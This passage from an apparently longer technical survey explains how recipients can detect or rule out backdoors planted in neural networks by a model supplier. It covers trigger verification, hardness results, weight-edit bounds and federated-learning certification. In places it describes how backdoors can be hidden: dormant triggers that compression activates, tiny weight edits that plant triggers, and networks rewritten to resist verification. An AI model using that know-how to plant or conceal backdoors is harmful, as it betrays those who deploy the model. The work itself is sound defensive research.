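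Turning a faster 3-SAT algorithm into an attack on cryptography isn't simple, because rewriting a cryptographic problem as a logic puzzle usually makes it much bigger. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an expository note that ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's direction, gives an example. Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from many sums, each slightly wrong. For a structured form of LWE with a secret of *n* zeros and ones, the note derives an attack that takes subexponential time if the errors are small enough and a theorem from the October work holds. At n = 1,024 with eight possible errors, the exponent in its formula is over 1,400, leaving out an unknown constant, whereas trying every secret would take only 2^1,024 steps. According to the note, no concrete crossover point can be given.

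The white-box random-feature backdoor and Bogdanov and colleagues' collisions depend on lattice problems without special structure, a class that includes ordinary LWE. In September, Hu (2026) proved in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* that two ranges of ordinary LWE can be solved in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). This is faster than exponential but far from polynomial, and the gain is small because ln ln n is only 2.6 even when *n* is a million.

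Structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient, suffered a more serious setback in November. Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on them in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n raised to a power of log n. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and some of the other findings strengthen the case for those systems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, likewise describes generic LWE as apparently still unbroken. The random matrices in the two backdoor constructions have independent entries and lack the algebraic structure that the new algorithm exploits, so this result doesn't affect them either.

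The November result also illustrates how little can be inferred about a particular size from a statement about growth. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack needs structures of extremely large degree, while the standards in use have degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, so an attack that is fast in the limit can be useless against a real system. Similarly, a detection problem that is hard in the limit can be easy for a real model, as the ResNet-18 figures show. Designers of encryption therefore estimate how much computation the best known attack would need at each key size. Choudhary and colleagues offer no such estimate for their classifiers.

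The hardness of sparse PCA follows instead from the planted clique conjecture. This concerns a network of *n* points joined at random, in which someone may have secretly picked *k* points and joined every pair of them. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether this has happened when *k* is well below √n. The main evidence is a set of proofs that broad families of algorithms fail. The October refutation has no direct bearing on the conjecture, because researchers have long known a quasi-polynomial algorithm for planted clique, which is already much faster than 2^(o(n)) requires. Subexponential algorithms for sparse PCA were also known before 2026. Choudhary and colleagues point out that these algorithms rule out a negligible advantage, and their own guarantee is only that the advantage is o(1).

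Indistinguishability obfuscation has candidate constructions based on assumptions that cryptographers take seriously, but Choudhary et al. and Bogdanov et al. both still described it as impractical in 2026. For a recipient, this impracticality currently matters more than whether the assumptions are true.

The consequences for recipients would depend on which of these assumptions failed. An efficient method for sparse PCA could expose Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor, but the recipient would first have to subtract the original weights, which they may not have. Bogdanov and colleagues use the lattice assumption only to show that outsiders can't find collisions. Their proof that honest and tampered models are close needs no assumption. If the lattice assumption failed, anyone might be able to produce colliding inputs, but recipients still couldn't tell whether the supplier had planted any.

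## Verifying that no trigger of a stated form exists

The undetectability theorems compare a supplied model with honest ones. A recipient can avoid this comparison by trying to prove a claim about the supplied model alone, for example that no small patch makes it give a chosen answer. Such a proof would hold however the supplier set the weights.

### The claim as a formula

Let *f* be an image classifier and *t* the label an attacker wants. Let *T* be the stated family of triggers, such as every 3 × 3 patch in every position, and write x[τ] for the image *x* with the patch τ written over part of it. The simplest version of the claim is

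there is no τ in T such that f(x[τ]) = t for every image x.

In other words, every patch fails on at least one image. This rules out only perfect triggers, and few real backdoors work every time, so a more useful claim sets a success rate θ:

there is no τ in T such that Pr[f(x[τ]) = t] ≥ θ,

where *x* is a random image from a stated set. The recipient has to prove this separately for each label *t*. Trying every patch isn't practical, because nine pixels with 256 brightness levels each have 256⁹ settings, or about 5 × 10²¹, in every position.

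Most research on verifying networks concerns robustness, which means that every image within a small distance of one given image gets the same label. A proof that no trigger exists has to cover the effect of each possible patch on many images, not just one.

### How to bound a network's outputs

Abstract interpretation is a way to reason about a whole range of inputs at once. Instead of following one number through the network, it follows limits that the number can't cross. Suppose a patch controls a pixel *p*, which can be anything from 0 to 1, while a pixel *q* outside the patch stays at 0.6. Two neurons use the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

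h₁ = ReLU(p + q), which lies between 0.6 and 1.6
h₂ = ReLU(p − q), which lies between 0 and 0.4.

If h₂ is the score for the attacker's label and h₁ is the score for another label, the attacker's label can never have the highest score. A few sums are enough to show this for every possible value of *p*.

The limits always contain the true values, but they may be too wide. If two neurons both equal *p*, their difference is always 0, yet simple intervals allow anything from −1 to 1. A method called DeepPoly reduces this problem by also recording straight-line limits on each neuron in terms of the previous layer, so that the two copies of *p* cancel. It still has to approximate any ReLU neuron whose input *z* could be negative or positive. If *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* below zero and *u* above it, the output can't exceed the line

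u(z − l) / (u − l),

but most of the region under that line contains no real outputs. These errors add up from layer to layer.

A failed proof may therefore mean only that the limits were too loose. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, call a verifier complete if it fails only when a real counterexample exists. A complete verifier can split each undecided neuron into two cases, negative input and positive input, because the neuron is exactly linear in each. With *n* undecided neurons there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check, so Li and colleagues describe the main obstacle as a trade-off between handling large networks and getting tight limits.

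### Proving that no patch fools a sample

Pham and Sun's *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) combines abstract interpretation with statistical sampling. For a chosen label *t* and patch size, each round of the method works as follows.

1. Draw *K* test images at random, leaving out any that the network gets wrong or already labels *t*.
2. Pick a position for the patch. Let the pixels there take any value from black to white, keep the rest of each image fixed, and compute limits on the scores. If the highest possible score for *t* is below the lowest possible score for another label on even one image, no patch in that position can fool all *K* images.
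3. If no single image settles the matter, combine the conditions for all *K* images, requiring the same patch in each, and ask a constraint solver whether any patch could meet them all.
4. If the solver finds a candidate, check that it really works, since the limits are loose. If it doesn't, or if the solver can't decide, search for a working patch by optimisation.
5. Repeat for every position. A 3 × 3 patch has 676 positions on an MNIST digit.

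A round is safe if the method rules out every position. If the method finds a patch that fools all *K* images, it tries that patch on the whole test set and reports a trigger if the success rate reaches θ.

The statistical part relies on a simple observation. A trigger that works on a share θ of images fools *K* random images together with probability at least θᴷ, so a round can be safe with probability at most 1 − θᴷ. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is

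1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

If rounds turn out safe much more often than 41% of the time, no such trigger exists. Pham and Sun check this with a sequential test, which decides after each round whether to stop. They allow a margin of 0.01 on either side, so the test compares p₀ = 0.4195 with p₁ = 0.3995. After *n* rounds, of which *z* were safe, it computes

R = (p₁/p₀)ᶻ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᶻ.

With both error rates set at 0.01, the test accepts the network as safe once R falls to 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. Each round proved safe multiplies R by 0.9523, so 95 such rounds in a row are enough. Pham and Sun needed 95 rounds for label 0 on a small network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. Label 2 took 188 rounds, which by the formula means the method failed to prove 55 of them safe.

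The test is stricter than it needs to be. If a trigger with a 90% success rate existed, the probability of six safe rounds in a row would be below 0.5%. The test requires 95 in a row because it has to distinguish a safe-round rate of 0.42 from one of 0.40. With a margin of 0.1, ten in a row would be enough, although networks with a safe-round rate only a little above 0.41 might then get no verdict. The current margin also means that the 1% limit on wrongly declaring a network safe strictly applies only to triggers that work at least 90.3% of the time.

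A larger *K* makes each round easier to prove safe, because a patch is less likely to work on ten images than on five, but it also makes each safe round weaker evidence. The table gives the number of consecutive safe rounds required at the same error rates and margin, and the average time Pham and Sun's program took per label on two ReLU networks.

| Success rate to rule out | Images per round | Safe rounds needed in a row | Time, 3 layers of 10 neurons | Time, 5 layers of 50 neurons |
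|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 95 | 32 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| 90% | 10 | 150 | 47 minutes | 8.2 hours |
| 80% | 5 | 155 | 56 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| 80% | 10 | 206 | 69 minutes | 10 hours (the limit) |

### Results on handwritten digits

Pham and Sun first tried to rule out perfect triggers, which work on every image tested. They took 51 MNIST networks trained on clean data, most with 10 to 50 neurons per layer and the largest with 1,024. For each network and each of the ten labels, they tried to prove that no 3 × 3 patch could make the network assign that label to all of the first 100 test images. They succeeded in 455 of 510 cases. The largest network took just under four hours.

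The more useful claim, about a 90% success rate, took much more computation to prove, so they tried it on only six of the smaller networks. With five images per round, they proved it for 39 of the 40 network-label pairs in the four networks that used ReLU or sigmoid activation functions. The two tanh networks were harder, and every run on the larger one reached the ten-hour limit. On the ReLU and sigmoid networks, many attempts to prove the claim for an 80% success rate also ran out of time.

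On the smaller tanh network, the method found two triggers for labels 2 and 5 that nobody had planted and that worked at least 80% of the time. Like the natural trojans in the TrojAI tests, they are real weaknesses but not evidence against the supplier. They don't count as false alarms here, because the recipient asked only whether a trigger existed.

Pham and Sun also tested how well the search finds planted triggers. They poisoned 45 small networks with a white 3 × 3 square. The backdoor worked at least 80% of the time in 33 of them, and the search recovered the exact square in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average. This was an easy test, because they searched using only images on which the square was already known to fool the network.

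The method covers some attacks that CBD's certificate mostly misses. Pham and Sun's proof allows a patch of any brightness. In the measure CBD uses, changing a 3 × 3 patch from black to white is a change of size 3, about twice the limit in the worked example above. Knowing the method also gains a supplier little, as long as the recipient tests with images the supplier hasn't seen. A supplier who knew the images could in principle build a backdoor that doesn't work on them.

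### What a "safe" verdict leaves out

A proof about 3 × 3 patches doesn't cover the 4 × 4 and 12 × 12 patches that Hong and colleagues used. The recipient can choose a larger patch, but the limits become looser as more pixels vary, so the method is more likely to be inconclusive.

The patch must also be the same, and in the same place, in every image. The sticker on Gu and colleagues' stop signs moved with the sign, so it falls outside the family, as do reflections and filters that cover the whole picture. Pham and Sun say that the method can handle some triggers that vary with the image, such as a pattern blended into it at a known strength, but that others are hard to describe mathematically. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoors use triggers that depend on the rest of the input, so a proof about fixed patches doesn't exclude them.

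Pham and Sun suggest covering irregularly shaped triggers with a large enough square. This works when a single image rules out a position, because the calculation lets every pixel in the square vary. It may fail when the solver combines several images, because the whole square must then look the same in each. An irregular trigger leaves some of the square's pixels unchanged, and those pixels differ between images.

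The claim also doesn't rule out a backdoor that works less often than the stated rate. With θ = 0.9, a trigger could still succeed 85% of the time. Even a 50% trigger could be useful to an attacker who can try again, since it would take two attempts on average.

### Why triggers are harder than robustness in the worst case

Complexity theory classifies problems by how hard their worst cases are. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. Robustness certification is in co-NP because an adversarial example proves that a network isn't robust.

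A trigger that has to work on every image in some continuous region doesn't provide such a quick proof, because checking it is itself a verification problem, about as hard as certifying robustness. Questions of the form "is there a τ such that, for every x, …?" belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes whose first level contains NP and co-NP.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that trigger detection is complete for this second level when the patch's pixels come from a finite set of values. This means that it is as hard as any problem there. The proof starts from a logical formula ψ with two groups of true-or-false variables, *u* and *v*, and the question of whether some choice of *u* makes ψ true for every choice of *v*. This question is known to be complete for the second level, and Wurm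 turns it into a question about a trigger:

1. Write "ψ is false" as a list of *m* short conditions that must all hold.
2. Build a small ReLU network M that counts how many of the conditions an input satisfies.
3. Let the patch contain the *u* variables and the rest of the image contain the *v* variables.
4. Give the image the attacker's label whenever M < m − ½, so that at least one condition fails.

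A patch then forces the attacker's label on every image exactly when its choice of *u* makes ψ true for every *v*. The rest of the image may contain values between 0 and 1, but Wurm shows that these never satisfy more conditions than the nearest zeros and ones would. Anyone who could always detect triggers quickly could therefore also quickly decide whether such a *u* exists.

Therefore, no method can always decide whether a trigger exists by calling a robustness verifier a number of times polynomial in the size of the problem, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists don't expect. Unlike the cryptographic results, this theorem concerns the hardest networks and doesn't describe a backdoor that a supplier could hide in an ordinary one.

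Wurm presents the theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the problem Pham and Sun tackled, but their problem is easier because they measure success on a finite set of test images. Anyone can check a proposed trigger by running the network on each image, so deciding whether a trigger exists is in NP, and proving that none exists is only as hard as robustness certification. The extra difficulty arises when the recipient wants a guarantee for every image in a continuous region.

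Wurm also warns about searches that let pixel values vary continuously, as Neural Cleanse does. In a network built for pixels that can only be 0 or 1, a value of ½ can make both a condition and its opposite count as false, creating a trigger that no permitted patch could reproduce. Wurm suggests this may explain why detectors sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. The explanation is weak for ordinary images because they have 256 brightness levels, and in Wurm's example a level next to the middle would work as a real trigger. It is still unknown whether the continuous version of the problem is equally hard.

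### Adding noise doesn't remove the hard cases

The networks in such proofs are constructed so that their weights fit together exactly. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that a recipient can't always make verification easy by slightly changing the weights at random to break up these arrangements.

In this setting, an adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) then changes every weight. The theorem rules out a complete verifier whose average running time is polynomial for every starting network, unless computers that use random numbers can efficiently solve every problem in NP. The 3-SAT algorithms known as of October 2026 are too slow to do that.

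The proof again turns a logic problem into a network. For a list of *m* conditions, the network's highest possible output is

(m − u*) / 3,

where u* is the smallest number of conditions that any assignment must leave unsatisfied. It is already known to be NP-hard to distinguish lists that can be satisfied completely from lists where at least a tenth of the conditions must fail. The highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The noise affects up to 14m + 4 weights, and its total effect also grows with *m*, but it is very unlikely to exceed the margin. The probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on the noisy network would therefore solve the original logic problem.

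Soltanalian says that this doesn't make typical trained networks hard to verify. A recipient's network may be easy to verify because many of its neurons stay on the same side of zero throughout the range being checked, leaving few cases to check separately. The recipient can also run a verifier with a time limit, and any proof it finishes in time is still valid.

A malicious supplier, however, can choose a network that is hard to verify. ReluSplitter, a tool for creating tests for verifiers, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided neurons. A supplier could do the same to prevent a recipient from completing a proof. The recipient's best response is to treat a timeout as a failure and reject the model, which puts the burden on suppliers to provide verifiable networks.

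### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best evidence about current tools comes from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). To solve a problem, a tool must prove a given property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds and splits undecided cases.

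The results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Parameters | Numbers that can vary | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generating road images and checking the distance to a vehicle | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying digits and small photographs | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Classifying photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

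How hard a network is to verify depends on how many of its inputs can vary, as well as on its size. Ladner and colleagues' largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be checked on it allow only one pixel to change. A network with tens of millions of weights can be manageable if only five inputs vary, while one with a few million can be too hard for every tool if all the pixels vary. This is encouraging for proofs about small patches, because a 3 × 3 patch on a greyscale image changes only nine input values.

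None of the competition's tasks is to check directly whether a backdoor exists, but its new format for stating properties allows one property to refer to several runs of the same network. The central step in Pham and Sun's method is to check whether one patch can fool the network on *K* images, which amounts to *K* runs that share the patch. A modern verifier could in principle perform that step, which might make the method practical for larger networks than those of 2022.

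Suppliers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this lowers their accuracy. One of the competition's tasks uses classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, the narrower of two such networks classified 83.5% of images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255. A verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%, even with 1,000 seconds per image. The competition's 60 test problems for these networks included many of the hardest cases, and the winner solved 38.

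A recipient also has to trust the verifier. The competition's scoring recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, but 94 for the tool in fourth place. A recipient can easily check a counterexample by running the network, but can't independently check a "safe" verdict that comes without a proof. The competition doesn't yet require these proofs, though its organisers hope to eventually. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, so their proofs may miss backdoors that depend on rounding, like Chen and colleagues'.

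### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they multiply varying quantities together and use more complicated functions than ReLU. The competition includes two small transformers that classify images, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. These models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The language models in Kaneko's experiments had at least 7 billion parameters, which is at least 90,000 times as many.

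One competition task involves text, but the network being verified is a small classifier with one hidden layer. A separate language model has already turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that model. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper that aims to verify large GPT models, but the competition has no task of this kind.

### Is the obstacle computation or specification?

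Verifying ordinary software became much less labor-intensive in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel had taken experts 20 person-years. This raises the question of whether AI could do the same for neural networks.

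AI has already helped to build verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition with a score of 2,279 against the winner's 2,344, was written in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.8. But writing a better verifier is different from writing the proof. Programmers divide software into parts with understandable purposes, which a person or an AI can use to construct a proof. A trained network usually has no parts whose purposes are understood, so verifiers calculate limits and split cases instead. AI may find better ways of doing this, but the time it has saved in writing software proofs isn't good evidence that it will.

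Software also has useful properties that apply to almost any program, such as not reading memory that doesn't belong to it. Küchler and colleagues' checker can prove a similar property for neural networks, the separation between users. "The model has no backdoor" isn't such a property, because someone first has to define the triggers and the bad outputs.

For image classifiers and small patches, Pham and Sun's definition is precise, and the main obstacle to verification is the amount of computation it requires. For language models, a recipient could state a similarly narrow claim, such as that no string of five tokens placed before any of 100 given requests makes the model start its reply with a given phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ such strings. Recipients currently can't prove even this claim because it would take too much computation, but better methods and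 hardware might change that.

They wouldn't solve the problem of specifying which triggers and outputs to rule out. Some of the triggers Kaneko tested were writing styles or sentence structures, which nobody can list in advance. Bad outputs are hard to define too. In Bulut's experiments, sending a request to a different web address was harmful only because the recipient hadn't asked for it. A supplier who knows which triggers and outputs a proof covers can choose others, so specification will probably remain the larger obstacle for general-purpose models.

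The specification is much easier to write for a network with a few inputs and a narrow job. One group of tasks in the competition concerns control systems described by two to six numbers, and the property must hold for every state within the stated limits. The three best tools proved the property in six of the 12 cases and found counterexamples in the other six. Such a proof doesn't need a list of possible triggers, because it covers every input the system is meant to accept. A backdoor can't then make the network violate the property, although it could still affect behaviour that the property doesn't restrict.

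## Bounding a change to a trusted original model

A recipient with a trusted original can ask a narrower question. If a company pays a supplier to fine-tune a public language model it trusts, any difference in behaviour between the two models comes from

Δ = supplied weights − original weights.

The company then only has to determine whether a change like this one could have added a backdoor. It can set a limit on Δ, check that the supplied model is within it, and rely on a proof that covers every change within the limit, rather than scanning Δ for suspicious patterns. The limit can apply to the size or form of the change.

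### How large an edit must be to change an answer

A classifier scores every label and chooses the one with the highest score. For a given input, the margin γ is the gap between the two highest scores. Let ‖Δ‖ be the Euclidean size of an edit, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Let L be the sensitivity of the scores to the weights, so that an edit of size ‖Δ‖ moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L‖Δ‖.

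Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove a lower limit on the size of any edit that changes the label:

1. Some other score has to catch up with the top one. If the top score falls by *a* and the other rises by *b*, then a + b must be at least γ.
2. The shortest way to do this is to move each score by γ/2. The distance moved is then √(a² + b²) = γ/√2.
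3. The edit can't move the scores further than L‖Δ‖, so L‖Δ‖ must be at least γ/√2. Therefore

‖Δ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 2 and L = 10, the limit is 2/14.14, or 0.14. No smaller edit can change this label, whichever weights the supplier altered. An edit of size 0.14 could move one weight by 0.14 or a million weights by 0.00014 each.

L is hard to find. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, so that its output is w₁w₂x. With x = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the output's sensitivity to the weights is √2. With both weights equal to 10, it is 14.1. No single value of L holds for every setting of the weights, so a guarantee needs a value that holds everywhere between the original and the edited model. In their experiments on trained image classifiers, Evans and Tanner estimate L from the slope at one setting of the weights. This is much easier,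 but the resulting threshold is only an estimate, not a certificate.

Earlier bounds avoided the estimate by assuming the worst at every layer. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, let every weight in a layer move by up to ε. If only the last layer changes, the gap between two scores can change by at most

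2ε · ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values that the layer receives. With 500 inputs averaging 1 and ε = 0.005, this comes to 5, which is more than enough to overturn a margin of 2. Tiny changes add up when there are many of them. For an earlier layer, the bound also includes a factor for each later layer, so it can quickly become too loose to be useful in a deep network.

### The smallest edit to one layer

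Evans and Tanner also give an exact answer when the supplier edits a single layer and wants the network to produce particular scores. Let *z* be the list of numbers that the layer receives for one input, and let *d* be the change that its output needs so that the later layers produce those scores. The smallest edit to the layer's weight matrix is

ΔW = d zᵀ / ‖z‖², with size ‖d‖ / ‖z‖.

If z = (3, 4) and the output has to rise by 1, the smallest edit adds (0.12, 0.16) to the weights. Its size is 0.2. Multiplying it by *z* gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, as required. For several inputs at once, the formula becomes

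ΔW = D Z⁺,

where the columns of Z and D are the lists *z* and *d* for each input, and Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix.

Finding *d* requires working backwards from the desired scores, so the formula assumes that the later layers are reversible near the current values. Evans and Tanner tested it on a five-layer network built to be reversible. The smallest edit according to the formula ranged from 0.104 to 0.421, depending on the layer. They then trained each layer separately to change the label while keeping the edit small. Every successful edit was larger than the formula's value, and the closest was 0.110 compared with 0.104. However, the formula also assumes that the attacker wants one exact set of scores. An attacker who only wants a different label may find another set that needs a smaller edit.

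A supplier who can edit several layers may need a smaller total change than a supplier who can edit only one of those layers, and never needs a larger change. A recipient should therefore confirm that the other layers haven't changed before applying the single-layer formula.

The formula also explains why a backdoor can fit in a low-rank edit. A matrix has rank *k* if *k* of its rows are independent and the rest are combinations of them. The edit d zᵀ has rank 1 because every row is a multiple of zᵀ. If the supplier wants to change the outputs for only *k* inputs, D has only *k* nonzero columns, so the edit's rank is at most *k*. It can be lower if the layer receives similar numbers for many inputs. Adapters such as LoRA are low-rank by design, but a recipient can't treat that as a sign of safety.

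### Backdoors that compression activates

Recipients often change a model's weights themselves by compressing it to make it run faster or use less memory. They might store each weight with fewer digits (quantisation), set the smallest weights to zero (pruning) or replace a weight matrix with one of lower rank. A malicious supplier can train a model that behaves normally when the recipient tests it uncompressed but contains a backdoor after compression.

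Earlier researchers had done this with quantisation and pruning. Evans and Tanner showed that lowering the rank works too. They used white squares as the triggers in images and an added token as the trigger for Phi-2, a small language model that answered questions about a text. In the low-rank tests below, they compressed only one layer.

| Model and data | Compression | Attack success, before → after | Ordinary accuracy, before → after |
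|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Rank 10 to 8 | 10.1% → 96.2% | 85.9% → 85.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Rank 10 to 8 | 10.0% → 98.4% | 93.7% → 93.3% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Rank 200 to 190 | 0.7% → 99.4% | 58.3% → 57.2% |
| Phi-2, question answering | Rank 2,560 to 1,500 | 45.5% → 86.0% | 84.0% → 77.5% |
| Phi-2, question answering | 20% of weights pruned | 32.0% → 99.3% | 90.0% → 64.5% |

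The image backdoors were dormant before compression. Their 10% success rate on CIFAR-10 is what a clean model would show, since about a tenth of the images belong to the attacker's class. The backdoors in Phi-2, however, already worked on a third or more of the triggered questions before compression. Pruning also obviously damaged that model.

The margin bound applies here because the delivered model serves as the original and the recipient makes the change, so they know its exact size. Evans and Tanner pruned a ResNet-18 that had a dormant backdoor and tracked one input with a margin of 2.55 and an estimated L of about 564. The formula gives 0.0032 as the smallest edit that could change the input's label. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by only 0.0020, so the label couldn't change. At 11% the edit exceeded the threshold, but the label didn't change until 17%, when the edit measured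 0.0914. The bound was safe but very cautious, since the edit that changed the label was 29 times the minimum.

For Phi-2, the bound implied that the recipient could reduce the rank from 2,560 to about 2,100 without changing the answers on the validation examples. A version of the exact formula that treats the later layers as linear gave a limit of about 1,900. Evans and Tanner describe this figure as a measure of sensitivity, not a formal guarantee.

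### Why a bound at known inputs misses an unknown trigger

Both the margin and L depend on the input. If the supplier edited only the last layer, L is ‖z‖, the size of the list of numbers entering that layer. An ordinary image with a margin of 2 and ‖z‖ = 10 has the limit calculated above, 0.14. A triggered image might have a margin of 0.5 and ‖z‖ = 50, in which case an edit of 0.007 could change its label. A recipient who measured only ordinary images would approve an edit 20 times as large as the one the attacker needs.

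The bound also adds little for inputs the recipient does have, because they can run the supplied model on those inputs and see whether the labels have changed. Calculating the bound is useful mainly before the edit is made, or when the recipient can't see the supplied weights.

To cover unknown triggers, the recipient would need the smallest value of γ/(√2·L) over every input that might contain a trigger. Finding that minimum requires reasoning about a whole family of triggers, which is the same difficulty that arises in verifying the model directly.

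A recipient could limit the size of the supplier's edit, and Garg and Goel's experiments from 2020 suggest that the limit would have to be very strict to rule out a backdoor. In one experiment, they allowed no weight in a 56-layer image classifier to move by more than 0.005. The resulting backdoor worked on 99.92% of images with the trigger, a 5 × 5 black patch, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.27% to 91.95%. The Euclidean size of the change was 5.65% of the size of the original weights. Text classifiers needed even smaller changes. In one that separated subjective sentences from objective ones, a change of 0.47% was enough for a backdoor that worked every time, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly.

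These edits change each weight only slightly, but their total size can be large. If a million weights each move by 0.005, the Euclidean size of the edit is 5, far above the 0.14 in the worked example. The experiments are therefore compatible with the margin bound.

Tighter limits weakened the attack. When no weight could move by more than 0.002, the backdoor in the 56-layer network worked 75% of the time, and the one in a 20-layer network only 18%. At 0.001, the backdoors in the text classifiers did little better than guessing. But these results come from one attack method, and a better method might succeed within the same limit. A very strict limit would also rule out much of the fine-tuning that the recipient wanted.

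### Certifying a region of weights

A recipient who expects many updates can work out in advance which weights would be acceptable. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest connected region of weight settings that all provably meet a stated requirement. If an update lands outside the region, the recipient can move it to a nearby point inside. They designed the method to stop ordinary updates from damaging what a model had already learned. But the guarantee doesn't depend on the data or algorithm behind the update, so it also holds for weights that a malicious supplier has set by hand.

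*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies a similar idea to control policies, which choose an action for each state of a system. Its region is a box around the original weights θ:

θ − α ≤ θ′ ≤ θ + α,

where α lists how far each weight may move. The method looks for the largest box in which every policy chooses a safe action in each of a given set of states. If the original policy isn't safe in those states, no such box exists.

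Suppose a controller brakes when w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ is positive, where s₁ and s₂ describe the state and the original weights are 1 and 0.5. In the state (2, −1) the sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the controller brakes. If each weight can move by up to α, the sum can fall by at most 2α + α = 3α, so the controller still brakes for any α below 0.5. To check that an updated controller still brakes in this state, the recipient only has to confirm that both weights have moved by less than 0.5.

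The guarantee covers only the states used in the calculation. A backdoor could respond to a different state, so these regions have the same gap as the margin bound unless the requirement covers a whole range of inputs.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) defines another kind of region, a set containing every model that training could produce after a data poisoner changes up to *k* examples. It also bounds how much the model's error on a given example can vary within the set. A supplier can hand over weights outside the set, but the recipient could check whether the supplied weights are inside it. If they are, the error bounds would hold even if the supplier had edited the weights directly.

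### Noise and voting in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send their updates to a central server, which averages them. Any participant may be malicious, so the server's operator wants to know how far a malicious update could have moved the final model. The operator can't compare the final model's answers with those of a clean version, because no clean version exists.

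*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has the server limit the damage in every round. After averaging, the server clips the weights, shrinking them if their Euclidean size exceeds a set limit, and then adds random noise. At the end, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final weights and combines their predictions for each input by vote.

The vote gives a direct guarantee about changes to the weights. Let p_A be a lower limit on the winner's share of the vote and p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's, and let the noise added to each weight have standard deviation σ. The theorem measures the difference between two noisy models by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this kind of noise is ‖Δ‖²/2σ². It follows that the winner stays the same for every change with

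‖Δ‖ ≤ σ √( −2 ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) ).

With shares of 70% and 10% and σ = 0.01, the limit is 0.0079. More noise raises it but makes the model less accurate.

This bound can cover an unknown trigger, unlike one calculated on test images, because the server can take the vote on each input as it arrives. If the vote is clear enough and the weights have moved by less than the limit, a noisy version of the clean model would have given the same answer. The bound is less useful to a recipient who has both the original and the supplied model, because they could run the original on the same input.

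The server still has to show that the final model is close to the hypothetical clean one. Xie and colleagues prove this under several assumptions. The attackers all act in one round, plant a pattern of limited size in their training examples, and then enlarge their updates by a known factor. After that round, everyone trains honestly, and the noise and clipping gradually reduce the difference between the two models. The training problem must also be convex, meaning roughly that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This excludes ordinary neural networks, and Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, on handwritten characters and loan records. The theorem also doesn't cover a participant who sends weights edited by hand.

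A later test with neural networks suggests that the method can harm the model's performance. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that adding enough noise to stop a stronger attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy on its main task by nearly half.

### Verification when the weights can vary

Certifying a region means checking every set of weights in it on every input of interest. Wurm proved that this is a fundamentally different problem from checking one fixed model.

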